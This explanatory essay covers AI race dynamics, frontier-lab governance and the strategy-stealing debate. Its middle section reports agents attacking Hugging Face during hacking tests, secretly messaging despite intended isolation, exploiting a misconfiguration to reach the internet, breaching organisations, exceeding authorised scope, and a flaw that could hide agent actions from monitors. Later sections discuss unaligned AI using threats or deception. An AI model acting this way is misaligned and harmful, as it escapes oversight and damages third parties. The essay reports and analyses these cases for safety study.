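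OpenAI changed its structure because it needed more computing power than donors would pay for. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped profit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board made its one serious attempt to restrain the chief executive, Sam Altman, by dismissing him, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within a week. In October 2025 the subsidiary dropped the profit cap and became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors but owns only about a quarter of it. The race model concerns safety levels rather than ownership, so it cannot explain all of this, but the need to keep up clearly pushed OpenAI towards investors.

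Altman and Brockman returned to the founders' theme on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want many companies to succeed rather than one, and propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Like the 2018 charter, this is a company's promise about its own conduct.

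### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Distrust also led to Anthropic's founding. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they felt its leadership was not taking the issues seriously. Their departure may have raised standards elsewhere, as he believes, but it also gave the race another strong competitor.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the race model does almost exactly this when everyone's capability is public, because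 its lead limits how much safety it can choose without falling behind.

The model does not support the usual defence of such a change, which is that a careful developer who stops leaves AI development to careless ones. If one of two teams quits for good, the other has no competitor and can choose complete safety. In the example with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower's expected value is 0.3 if it races and would be 0.5 if it could credibly quit. But every team in the model is careless only because of competition. Anthropic's defence works if some rivals would be careless anyway, or if so many remain that losing one changes little. Both seem likely in practice, though a company that wants to continue also has a motive to think so.

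By November Anthropic was at the front of the field and acted with more restraint. It postponed pretraining for its next model, the long first stage of building it, until at least January 2027. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had no incident or credible concern of one. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring. Smaller research continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

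Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay may be a substantial sacrifice, but the company that made it was ahead, as the model would predict. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors.

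### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's pauses are harder to reconcile with a race to the bottom, because a team that cared only about winning would probably have kept training. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said it was acting on its commitment to slow or stop development when a risk was unacceptable. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said that pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

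However, both pauses followed incidents that made the danger obvious, and even a selfish team fears a disaster that would hurt it too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. The pauses were also brief. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always overrides caution, but they don't show that a company would stop for a year because of a danger it could only predict.

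The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release costs revenue, but the developer can still use the model for its own research, so it loses less of its lead than it would by not training the model. Shelving may not avoid much danger either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", said an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

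### Attempts to agree on restraint

The teams in the race model would all gain from an agreement they could enforce. With two teams, no information, and both µ and enmity set to 1, each team has an expected value of 0.25, because it wins half the time and then succeeds half the time. If both chose complete safety, each team's expected value would double to 0.5. But either could then improve its chances by secretly taking fewer safety precautions, so the agreement would collapse without some way to detect and punish cheating.

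In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter fits the model well, because employees of competing companies seem to want something that none of their employers would choose alone. But they asked only for the option of slowing down, and they cannot bind their companies. By December the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed some limits on the pace but had not agreed on a common one. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI has called for shared standards so that caution does not become a competitive disadvantage.

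The voluntary White House accord of September is the closest thing to a common agreement among the American companies. On 3 December, officials and the six companies set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal safety team and an outside auditor for each company by the end of the year, then minimum internal standards and a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

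None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. They could make an agreement easier to reach if auditors let each company learn whether its rivals take similar precautions. OpenAI complained that it could not tell. Without a penalty, a company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering binding regulation, which would address this problem more directly.

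Alexandr Wang's case shows the awkward position of a single company. Nearly two years after his advertisement about winning the AI war, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and asked the whole industry to change course. In Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian points out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. A team in the race model can be just as aware of the danger and still have no reason to stop alone.

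### What the laboratories' own agents did

In the race model, a team chooses its exact chance of disaster, but real developers do not know theirs. The incidents of 2026 show how far an AI system can depart from what its developer wants.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that four other services were also affected. OpenAI had meant its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, but they found a way to exchange messages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how alarm grew when people learned that this had gone unnoticed for months.

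In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company's models had broken into real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

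Neither company intended these incidents, which show that a developer can sincerely want its system to stay within limits and still fail to keep it there. The incidents are not evidence of how often ordinary products misbehave, because they happened in unusual conditions, and several involved models that researchers were testing for hacking skill. Outside inspection helped to find weaknesses that well-meaning developers had missed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, discovered a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

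By November some employees thought the problem was getting worse. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the models' power and people's control over them. Most readers cannot check these accounts, but the accounts are consistent with the trend in public incidents. A race leaves less time to close the gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make rivals less able to cooperate on safety research and encourage secrecy that prevents public debate.

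### What power does to the winner

If a careful group wins anyway and its AI obeys, how much depends on the character of the person in charge? In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied a related question, whether national leaders affect economic growth. Leaders often lose office because their country is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader can be misleading. Jones and Olken therefore looked at 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

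Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where the ruler had faced few constraints, and there was no clear effect in democracies. Growth could rise or fall, since some autocrats had been helping it and others holding it back. China, for example, grew faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976. Growth is a narrow measure of how well somebody rules, but the pattern is relevant to superintelligence because a person who controlled it without effective checks would be more like an autocrat than a prime minister. Their character would therefore matter most when nobody could correct them.

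Power may also change character, though the evidence is weaker than the saying "power corrupts" suggests. In a 2006 study, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over somebody and then draw an E on their own foreheads. Those people were nearly three times as likely as others to draw it so that it read correctly from their own point of view, which the researchers took as a sign of ignoring other people's perspectives. Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, repeated the experiment with students at many universities and did not find the effect.

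Power posing had a similar history. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that 42 people who held expansive postures had hormonal changes and took more risks. A 2015 study of 200 people found that the postures made them feel more powerful but did not reproduce the other effects. Carney later said she no longer believed the effects were real.

A 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues came somewhat closer to real rule than experiments in which people remember having power or stand with their hands on their hips. Participants decided how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice took more at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but this difference faded with time. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish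 if being moral was unimportant to their sense of themselves, but less selfish if it was important.

These studies are small and involve low stakes, so they do not justify a confident prediction about anyone who wins an AI race. At most, they suggest that some people may handle power better than others, and that good behaviour at the start is weak evidence of good behaviour later. The winner also will not be a random person, because people who badly want power are more likely to compete for it.

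### Why sincerity does not identify the good actor

Almost everyone thinks they are good. In 2014 Constantine Sedikides and colleagues reported that about 80 prisoners in England rated themselves as kinder, more moral and more trustworthy than the average member of the public. The prisoners claimed to be better than average on every trait in the study except obeying the law.

Suppose half of all would-be leaders have good values, and that 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones sincerely believe their own values are good. Learning that a leader holds this belief raises the chance that their values are good only from 50% to about 51%. Even a perfect lie detector would help little, because it would show only that the leader was sincere.

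Sincere people can also misjudge risk, and a race favours whoever underestimates it most. Imagine five well-meaning developers considering a project with a 20% chance of disaster. They estimate the chance at 5%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 35%, and each will go ahead only if its estimate is below 10%. Their average estimate is exactly right, but the developer that estimated 5% goes ahead. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Fear of a rival makes the problem worse by raising the risk that each developer will accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

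Sutskever's 2017 email describes much the same problem among friends. Musk feared Hassabis, while Sutskever and Brockman feared giving Musk too much control and were unsure about Altman's motives, even though everyone in the OpenAI group had joined to prevent a dictatorship. None of them could work out whom to trust by examining his own intentions. They would have needed a structure that was safe even if they trusted the wrong person.

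An actor that accepts limits others can enforce gives better evidence of good intentions than one that only professes them, especially if the limits make it give up something it values. The evidence is still imperfect, because a weak actor may plan to remove the limits once it is strong. Outsiders can at least check whether anyone else has the power to prevent that. Nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from dropping its pledge to pause, and the company withdrew the pledge when it judged that keeping it would help less careful rivals.

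## Whether every set of values can use the same strategies

Races reward teams that take more risks, so a developer's values can affect its chance of winning. But many ways of gaining influence, such as earning money or buying chips, work equally well whatever a group wants the influence for. If all of them did, no set of values would have an advantage, and a group's influence at the end of a takeoff would depend mainly on what it had at the start.

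Paul Christiano (2019) stated this idea precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence over the future". Christiano treats this as a plausible default, though not exactly true, and looks for ways it could fail.

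Flexible influence means resources and power whose use can be decided later, such as money, computing power or territory. The flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips can start building factories at once, while people who are still arguing about ethics can buy the same land and leave it empty until they have decided. If every set of values can use the same strategies, people lose little by waiting.

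The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where stealing a strategy means copying it. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then win by using that strategy, since an extra mark is never a disadvantage.

### Taylor's result for majorities

Christiano's argument starts from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total of 1 among the players. The division may also depend on a fact the players do not know, such as which asteroids are richest in metal. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap payoffs.

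Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, and knows how everyone else chooses their actions. Taylor proves that it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. Christiano applies this to a world in which humans hold 99% of resources and unaligned AI holds 1%. Here *k* is 100, and the humans form 99 groups, each as large as the AI. The proof then has four steps:

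1. The AI has a policy, which may include some randomness. It might mine asteroids with a probability of 70% and build solar panels with a probability of 30%.
2. Each human group adopts the same policy and makes its own random choice, independently of the others.
3. All 100 players now follow the same policy in a game that treats them alike, so they all have the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 and the humans together expect 99/100.

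The humans do not need to know which asteroids are richest, because their policy rests on the same guess as the AI's, and a bad guess hurts everyone equally. They also do not need to keep secrets better than the AI does, because the 99 groups do not coordinate with one another.

A majority can sometimes do much better than this. In another of Taylor's games, everyone names a number, and the players who name the most popular one share the prize. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a random number between 1 and 1,000, the other 49 together can expect at most 0.1% of the prize. So a well-meaning minority cannot take reassurance from the theorem.

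A reader commented on Taylor's post that a majority can also get less than its proportionate share. Suppose five players have a dollar each and pick red or blue. Everyone who picks the more popular colour loses their dollar, and the others divide the money. Two allies can pick different colours, so that one of them always wins. The other three do best by splitting two to one, which leaves each side with $2.50. Three fifths of the players then get only half the money, which is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them, since the largest *k* that fits a 60% coalition is 2.

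Taylor's own main reservation is that a good strategy depends on circumstances. If the AI buys the land next to its factory, 99 human groups gain nothing by bidding for the same land. They need to buy land next to their own factories, which means working out the general method behind the AI's decision. Taylor says it is not obvious how to do this.

### What would follow if the assumption were true

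Christiano thinks real life is similar in some important ways to a symmetric game with a fixed prize, though it isn't exactly one. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one, with the profits going into a different bank account. He also thinks the total at stake is nearly fixed, because it depends on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Colonising space a few decades sooner would add little, since the stars change over billions of years.

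Some strategies work only for common values. For example, someone who does business mainly with people who share their values will find more partners if those values are widespread. A minority therefore cannot copy a majority in this respect, although a majority can copy a minority.

If the assumption held, a general rise in capability would not favour any particular values, and kind and cruel groups would do equally well for their size. If AI made all 100 players in the example a thousand times as productive, the humans would still have 99% of the influence and the unaligned AI 1%. If growth had increasing returns, humans who pooled their resources could get more than 99%.

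This is good news only if the right people hold most of the resources when the assumption begins to apply. A dictator who had 99% of them would also keep that share. If one company gained most of the world's capability in the first months of a takeoff, then under the assumption everyone else would have no way to win it back.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a related doubt in a comment on Christiano's post. He usually worries about cases in which developers fail to solve alignment but deploy their systems anyway, and there he would expect unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. The 99-to-1 split fits a world in which most developers succeed and a few build unaligned systems by accident or out of malice.

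### Goals that are easier to build into AI and institutions

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If developers could build very capable AI but every such system would try only to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless for anyone else.

A milder version of this problem could remain even if AI did what its controllers intended. Developers train AI partly by scoring its work, so they can more easily train it for goals they can check. A trading firm can see within a day whether its AI made money, but a school may wait 20 years to find out whether its AI helped children become wise.

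Institutions have the same bias. Large organisations may work better when they pursue something measurable, so a society could end up organised around extensions of short-term measures such as sales or test scores. Christiano is less concerned about this than about AI, because he thinks institutions are much worse than people at defending their own interests. A company with 10,000 employees may be cleverer than any one of them, but most of its influence turns into wages and dividends, which people spend as they like. This argument would be weaker if AI replaced the employees, because only the shareholders would then be paid.

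### The need to keep people alive and undeceived

An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, at least until they have told it what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't have this constraint, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people need. The advantage might also go the other way, because machines depend on power stations and chip factories that an enemy could destroy.

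As an extreme defence, people could go into cold storage and have their AI revive them when the danger had passed. Christiano thinks this could work but would make most people very unhappy, and that it will almost certainly not be necessary.

People's minds may be harder to protect. If an AI is designed to do whatever Paul wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking only to people he trusts, in controlled conditions. Christiano worries that people may not accept this, because cutting off contact with others is a greater sacrifice than hiding from physical danger.

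Persuasion can also favour some values even when nobody is attacking anyone. A simple creed may win converts more easily than a subtle moral outlook that takes years to learn, even if both have equally good AI arguing for them. Advocates of the subtle outlook could copy every technique their rivals use and still lose, because their outlook is harder to explain.

Values also drift from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his descendants share them. Christiano calls this the most obvious and important way in which the assumption has failed historically, but he is about ten times less worried about it than about other kinds of drift. His own values exist because many earlier generations gave way to the next, and he thinks he should treat his successors similarly. He also thinks machines may soon make most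 decisions, in which case people would not have to hand control to the next generation. He is more concerned about unusual changes, such as genetic engineering that substantially alters what people want.

### Threats, recklessness and easier coordination

Taylor's theorem assumes that the players cannot destroy the prize, but they can. An AI that could survive on a ruined planet might demand resources in return for not ruining it. Human groups could not credibly make the same threat, because carrying it out would kill them. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the failures into categories in a comment on Christiano's post, says that bargaining under such threats would have unpredictable results.

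Small groups can also have more reason to be reckless than large ones, even if both have the same attitude to risk. Suppose a shortcut would raise a group's share of the future by half a percentage point but add a 1% chance of human extinction. A group that starts with 1% would have 1.5% if humanity survived, so its expected share would rise to about 1.49%. A group that starts with 99% would have 99.5% if humanity survived, but its expected share would fall to about 98.5%.

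The problem gets worse if other groups copy the shortcut. If 100 groups of equal size all took it, their gains would cancel out and, assuming independent risks, the chance of avoiding extinction would fall to about 37%. Everyone would end up worse off, as in the race model.

Christiano does not think recklessness is a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI alignment, points out that some people might want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering. Christiano agrees that people who wanted a barren universe would have an advantage.

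Simple goals may also make cooperation easier. AI systems with the same measurable goal can pool their resources to pursue it. People who want flexible influence first have to agree on who will control what they produce. If cooperation doubled what a group could achieve, a united minority with 1% of resources could end up with about 2% of the influence, assuming everyone else stayed divided.

Christiano expects people to cope with this. They could divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly and negotiate later about how to use them, or hold a lottery for control. Wei Dai is less optimistic, and cites Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. Whether people can cope probably depends on how much they trust one another, since few would enter a lottery if they thought the winner might enslave them.

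One failure fits none of these groups. It concerns influence over simulated civilisations, and Christiano gives it little weight.

### Spending on the present

People want many things besides influence over the distant future, such as holidays, good food and medical care for their parents. An unaligned AI may want none of these things. An agent that values growth as an end in itself would also spend nothing on the present. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like".

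Suppose the AI invests all of its 1% in gaining future influence, while humans invest a tenth of their 99%. The AI has invested 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so the AI ends up with 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9%. Its share has risen about ninefold without any advantage in skill.

Christiano regards this as a one-time gain. The humans' 9.9 units can grow as fast as the AI's one unit, so the AI's share rises to 9% and stays there. He thinks the majority might even recover part of the loss by taxing savers.

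But this works only if the humans put their 9.9 units into a fund and reinvest all the returns. Suppose instead that both sides earn 10% a year on their resources, and that the AI reinvests all its returns while the humans reinvest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest. The AI's resources then grow by 10% a year and the humans' by 1%, so the AI would catch up after about 54 years, despite starting with 1% of the total. A fast takeoff with much higher returns could shorten this to a few years.

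Wei Dai objects that even a one-time loss could be very serious. People who thought carefully about the future might wish they had invested much more in it, and by then much of what they could have achieved would be out of reach. Christiano replies that he does worry about people who fail to understand or care about the long term, particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

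Moral scruples can have the same effect as spending. Wei Dai suggests that the most efficient way to gain resources might involve running large numbers of digital minds that suffer. People who found this abhorrent would have to use a less efficient method or give up part of what they were trying to protect. How much this matters depends on how often cruelty is the most efficient method, which nobody knows for technologies that do not exist yet.

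### Strategies that people do not understand

Wei Dai's most general objection is that people cannot copy a strategy they do not understand. A superintelligent AI might follow a plan that no human could recognise as one, such as quietly buying the rights to an obscure technology that becomes vital ten years later. If the humans' own AI only carries out their immediate wishes, it will not do the same, because nobody will think to ask for it.

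Christiano replies that he imagines the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find the plan, rather than watching the rival and copying it. The user can ask for influence they will be able to use later and leave the AI to work out how to get it, so they do not have to say "start a car company". An AI that knew which technologies were likely to become vital would buy them for its user for the same reason its rival buys them for itself.

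Wei Dai answers with an example from chess. Someone playing a superhuman program may realise that the program is getting the better position, but this does not help them find a better move. Their only option is to hand every decision to their own program that tries to win. This is safe in chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but it is less clear what counts as influence that a person can still use later. Users who have to approve every step will fall behind, but without those approvals they will find out only afterwards whether the AI understood what staying in control meant.

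Christiano and Wei Dai did not settle the disagreement. Christiano's reply seems right if alignment works well enough for people to give an AI a very broad instruction and trust the result. If alignment works only for narrow tasks that people can check, Wei Dai is right, and cautious users will fall behind anyone willing to hand control to an AI.

Wei Dai also suggests that the "assumption" is really a goal, since the point is to work on making it true. Christiano agrees that the goal should have a better name of its own.

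### Value-neutral AI

One way to pursue that goal is to build AI that serves different aims equally well. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, calls this property value-neutrality in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). If people with many different goals all received copies of the same value-neutral AI, the distribution of resources among those goals would stay roughly the same. Hubinger proposes measuring value-neutrality by taking the standard deviation of how much the AI helps each goal, where zero means it helps all of them equally.

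An AI can be aligned with two users without being neutral between them. Suppose two people each have 50 units of resources. One wants profit and the other wants the people in her town to be happier. The AI obeys both of them, but it multiplies the first person's resources by ten and the second person's by two, because profit is easier to measure. They now have 500 and 100 units, so the profit-seeker's share has risen from half to 83%.

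Christiano's idea of flexible influence is a partial answer. The second person could tell the AI to make money first and spend it on the town later, and she too would have 500 units. But she would eventually need help turning the money into happiness, and the AI would still be bad at that.

The first definition doesn't account for some goals being much harder than others. A reader's comment on it gives the example of someone who wants perpetual-motion machines. No AI can help with that, so any AI would look biased. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, Hubinger therefore measures how well an AI does compared with what is possible. If its choices are as good as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 available actions, it has 10 bits of optimisation power for that goal, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A random pick from the best quarter would correspond to 2 bits. A neutral AI would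 have about the same number of bits for every goal that people might want it to pursue.

The bias can also favour some of a person's values over others. Hubinger imagines an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, he may give it more and more influence for that purpose without realising that his other values will lose out. He may also have little choice if Google's competitors are using similar systems.

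Shah asks why people could not tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it understands the others. A developer could do this, but it would lose ground to competitors who did not. Hubinger would also like to separate an AI's problem-solving ability from its goals, to check that the problem-solving part is neutral. Shah doubts that the two can be cleanly separated.

Hubinger thinks training methods do favour measurable goals. This fits METR's caution about Anthropic's index of test scores, which covers tasks that are easy to verify. If AI improves fastest on such tasks, people whose goals are also easy to verify will gain more from each new model. Their advantage could shrink if developers learned to train AI on long-term or disputed goals, but anyone who mainly wants profit has little reason to pay for that research.

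### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll on his post, 23 readers estimated the probability that the approximation was good enough, and most disagreed with him. The median estimate was 28%, and the estimates ranged from 5% to 75%. The readers chose to take part, so the poll mainly shows that people who had thought about the question disagreed widely with one another.

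His conclusion does not depend entirely on copying, because a large majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources threatens to release a plague, the humans with the other 99% can cut off its electricity, seize its computers or refuse to trade with it, instead of threatening a plague of their own. They can also ban dangerous shortcuts and tax groups that save everything to gain power later.

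To stop a dangerous group, a majority has to discover the danger in time and agree on a response. A small group that keeps its plans secret might win before anyone else knows there is a contest, leaving no time to copy the plan or stop it. A majority that cannot agree on who should act may do nothing. Majorities can also be wrong about whom to stop, and one that can shut down a dangerous AI project can use the same methods against a harmless group with unpopular values.

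## Whether competition selects for some values over others

If groups could all use the same strategies whatever their values, even a long competition would leave each group with roughly the share it started with. Many writers instead expect competition to gradually remove whatever does not help its holder win. A firm with few rivals can give its staff long holidays, but it may have to stop once a harder-working rival appears. Over thousands of generations of people or machines, the same pressure might remove art, kindness or even consciousness.

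### Where the worry comes from

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined minds that run on computers, copy themselves and remove whatever slows them down. Humour, music and play may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, but a digital worker without them might earn more and so make more copies of itself. If conscious experience also used resources without making these minds more productive, the economy could keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it. Bostrom concluded that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

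The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much wider audience in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which uses the name of an ancient god, Moloch, for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month. If they all run a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. If one farmer switches his filter off, he earns $999, but if everyone copies him, nobody earns anything.

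Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, some way for traits to carry over, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions if developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that win customers or battles. Hendrycks expected the survivors to be good at replacing people, deceiving them and gaining power. He dropped the assumption that AI does what its controllers intend, because selection could change the systems' goals as each developer kept whatever worked best.

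Competition has already changed human life in ways that almost nobody chose. Assadi gives the spread of farming as an example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers.

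Modern life may make this pressure look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although this probably makes their economies less competitive. Assadi suggests that such choices persist partly because people now have much more wealth than they need to survive. Technology also changes too fast for competition to select the institutions that suit it. Both conditions could end if growth reached a physical limit.

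### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith separated several versions of the problem in a 2025 talk, "Can Goodness Compete?" He began by distinguishing labour from the values that direct it and from the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. The children don't have to be good at fighting to be protected.

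Carlsmith thinks that AI will eventually outcompete human labour in almost every job. But human values could still compete if AI systems worked on people's behalf.

AI systems with good values might lose to competitors. One possible reason is the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make an AI system do what its controllers intend. Carlsmith sets this aside to examine a disadvantage that would remain even if alignment took no extra resources. An AI that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both, however well its developers understand it, because the disadvantage comes from the values themselves.

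He then divides competition into two kinds. In the first, every participant would prefer a different outcome. Two civilisations racing to settle the universe might burn most of what they find to travel faster, even though both would rather go slowly and have more left. Arms races and Alexander's fish farms work the same way. Agreements are hard to enforce, but every participant has a reason to want one, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make them easier.

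The second kind is a contest with "locust-like" power-maximisers, which pursue growth for its own sake. If burning a whole galaxy let a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster, a power-maximiser would burn it. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would refuse, and so would an AI that wanted to fill it with paperclips. Rivals could not agree a treaty against waste with a power-maximiser, because it does not regard the burning as waste. It may also like building weapons, in which case they could not negotiate an end to the arms race either.

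This is strictly true only of an agent that values the burning or the fighting itself. One that wanted to own as much as possible could still accept a border if it expected to lose more from a war than it would gain. Carlsmith also admits that he is free to pick the worst rival from all conceivable sets of values, and perhaps nobody will ever build that one. But he thinks there is gradual pressure toward such values. A company that begins to treat growth as its purpose, rather than as a way to pay for something else, may gain a small advantage over one that does not.

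### How fast selection would work

The time this takes depends on how much the rivals' values slow their growth. We can call this handicap *h*, where an *h* of 10% means the rivals' growth rate is 10% lower than the power-maximisers'. Each time the power-maximisers double their resources, their size relative to their rivals rises by a factor of 2^h. If they start with 1% of the total, they are 1/99 the size of their rivals. To catch up, their relative size has to rise by a factor of 99, or about 2^6.63, which takes about 6.63/h doublings.

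The Sun's total output sets a rough limit on growth within the solar system. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so energy use could double about 44 times before it reached that limit.

| Rivals' handicap | Doublings until the group draws level | Group's share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 66 | 18% |
| 25% | 27 | 95% |
| 50% | 13 | over 99.9% |

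(The table counts doublings of the group's own resources. The total grows a little more slowly, so the shares would be somewhat higher by the time the total reached the Sun's output.)

A 1% handicap is nearly harmless here. To draw level, the group would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰, which is impossible because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. With a 10% handicap, the group would draw level only once the two sides together were using the energy output of tens of thousands of stars like the Sun.

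Large handicaps are a different matter, and easy to imagine. If growth is proportional to what a group reinvests, people who spend a quarter of their surplus on art, leisure and care for the weak have a 25% handicap against a rival that reinvests everything. People today consume most of what they produce, so they would have to become much thriftier to get their handicap down to 10%, or else stop such a rival from growing.

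A fast takeoff would shorten the time this takes without changing the number of doublings. At 3% annual growth, 44 doublings take about a thousand years. If output doubled every month, they would take less than four years. The power-maximisers would end up with the same share either way, but with monthly doublings other people would have very little time to notice the trend and respond.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

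The calculation assumes that each group grows on its own land and leaves the others alone. Conquest could be much faster. A group with 1% of the total that conquered an equally large neighbour would have 2%. If it lost nothing in the fighting and kept doubling this way, it would have 64% after six rounds, even with no economic growth. It would need its victims to stay divided, because the other 99% could easily defeat it in the first round if they acted together.

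A race for unclaimed territory can also magnify a small advantage. At half the speed of light, a probe takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. One that travels 1% faster arrives about two years earlier and can claim the whole star. The faster side might therefore take nearly everything beyond the starting point, whereas a 1% advantage in ordinary growth would barely increase its share. People who wanted to think carefully before launching probes would be especially disadvantaged.

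Claims made this way last only if their owners can defend them. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80% chance, roughly, that space favours defenders, since attackers would have to send their forces a very long way. On that view, people could tolerate neighbouring power-maximisers, and the reader estimated that doing nothing about them would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. One reason for doubt, raised in the same discussion, is that the most efficient structures in space may be huge and unable to dodge attacks, so a cautious owner would have to build something smaller or less productive.

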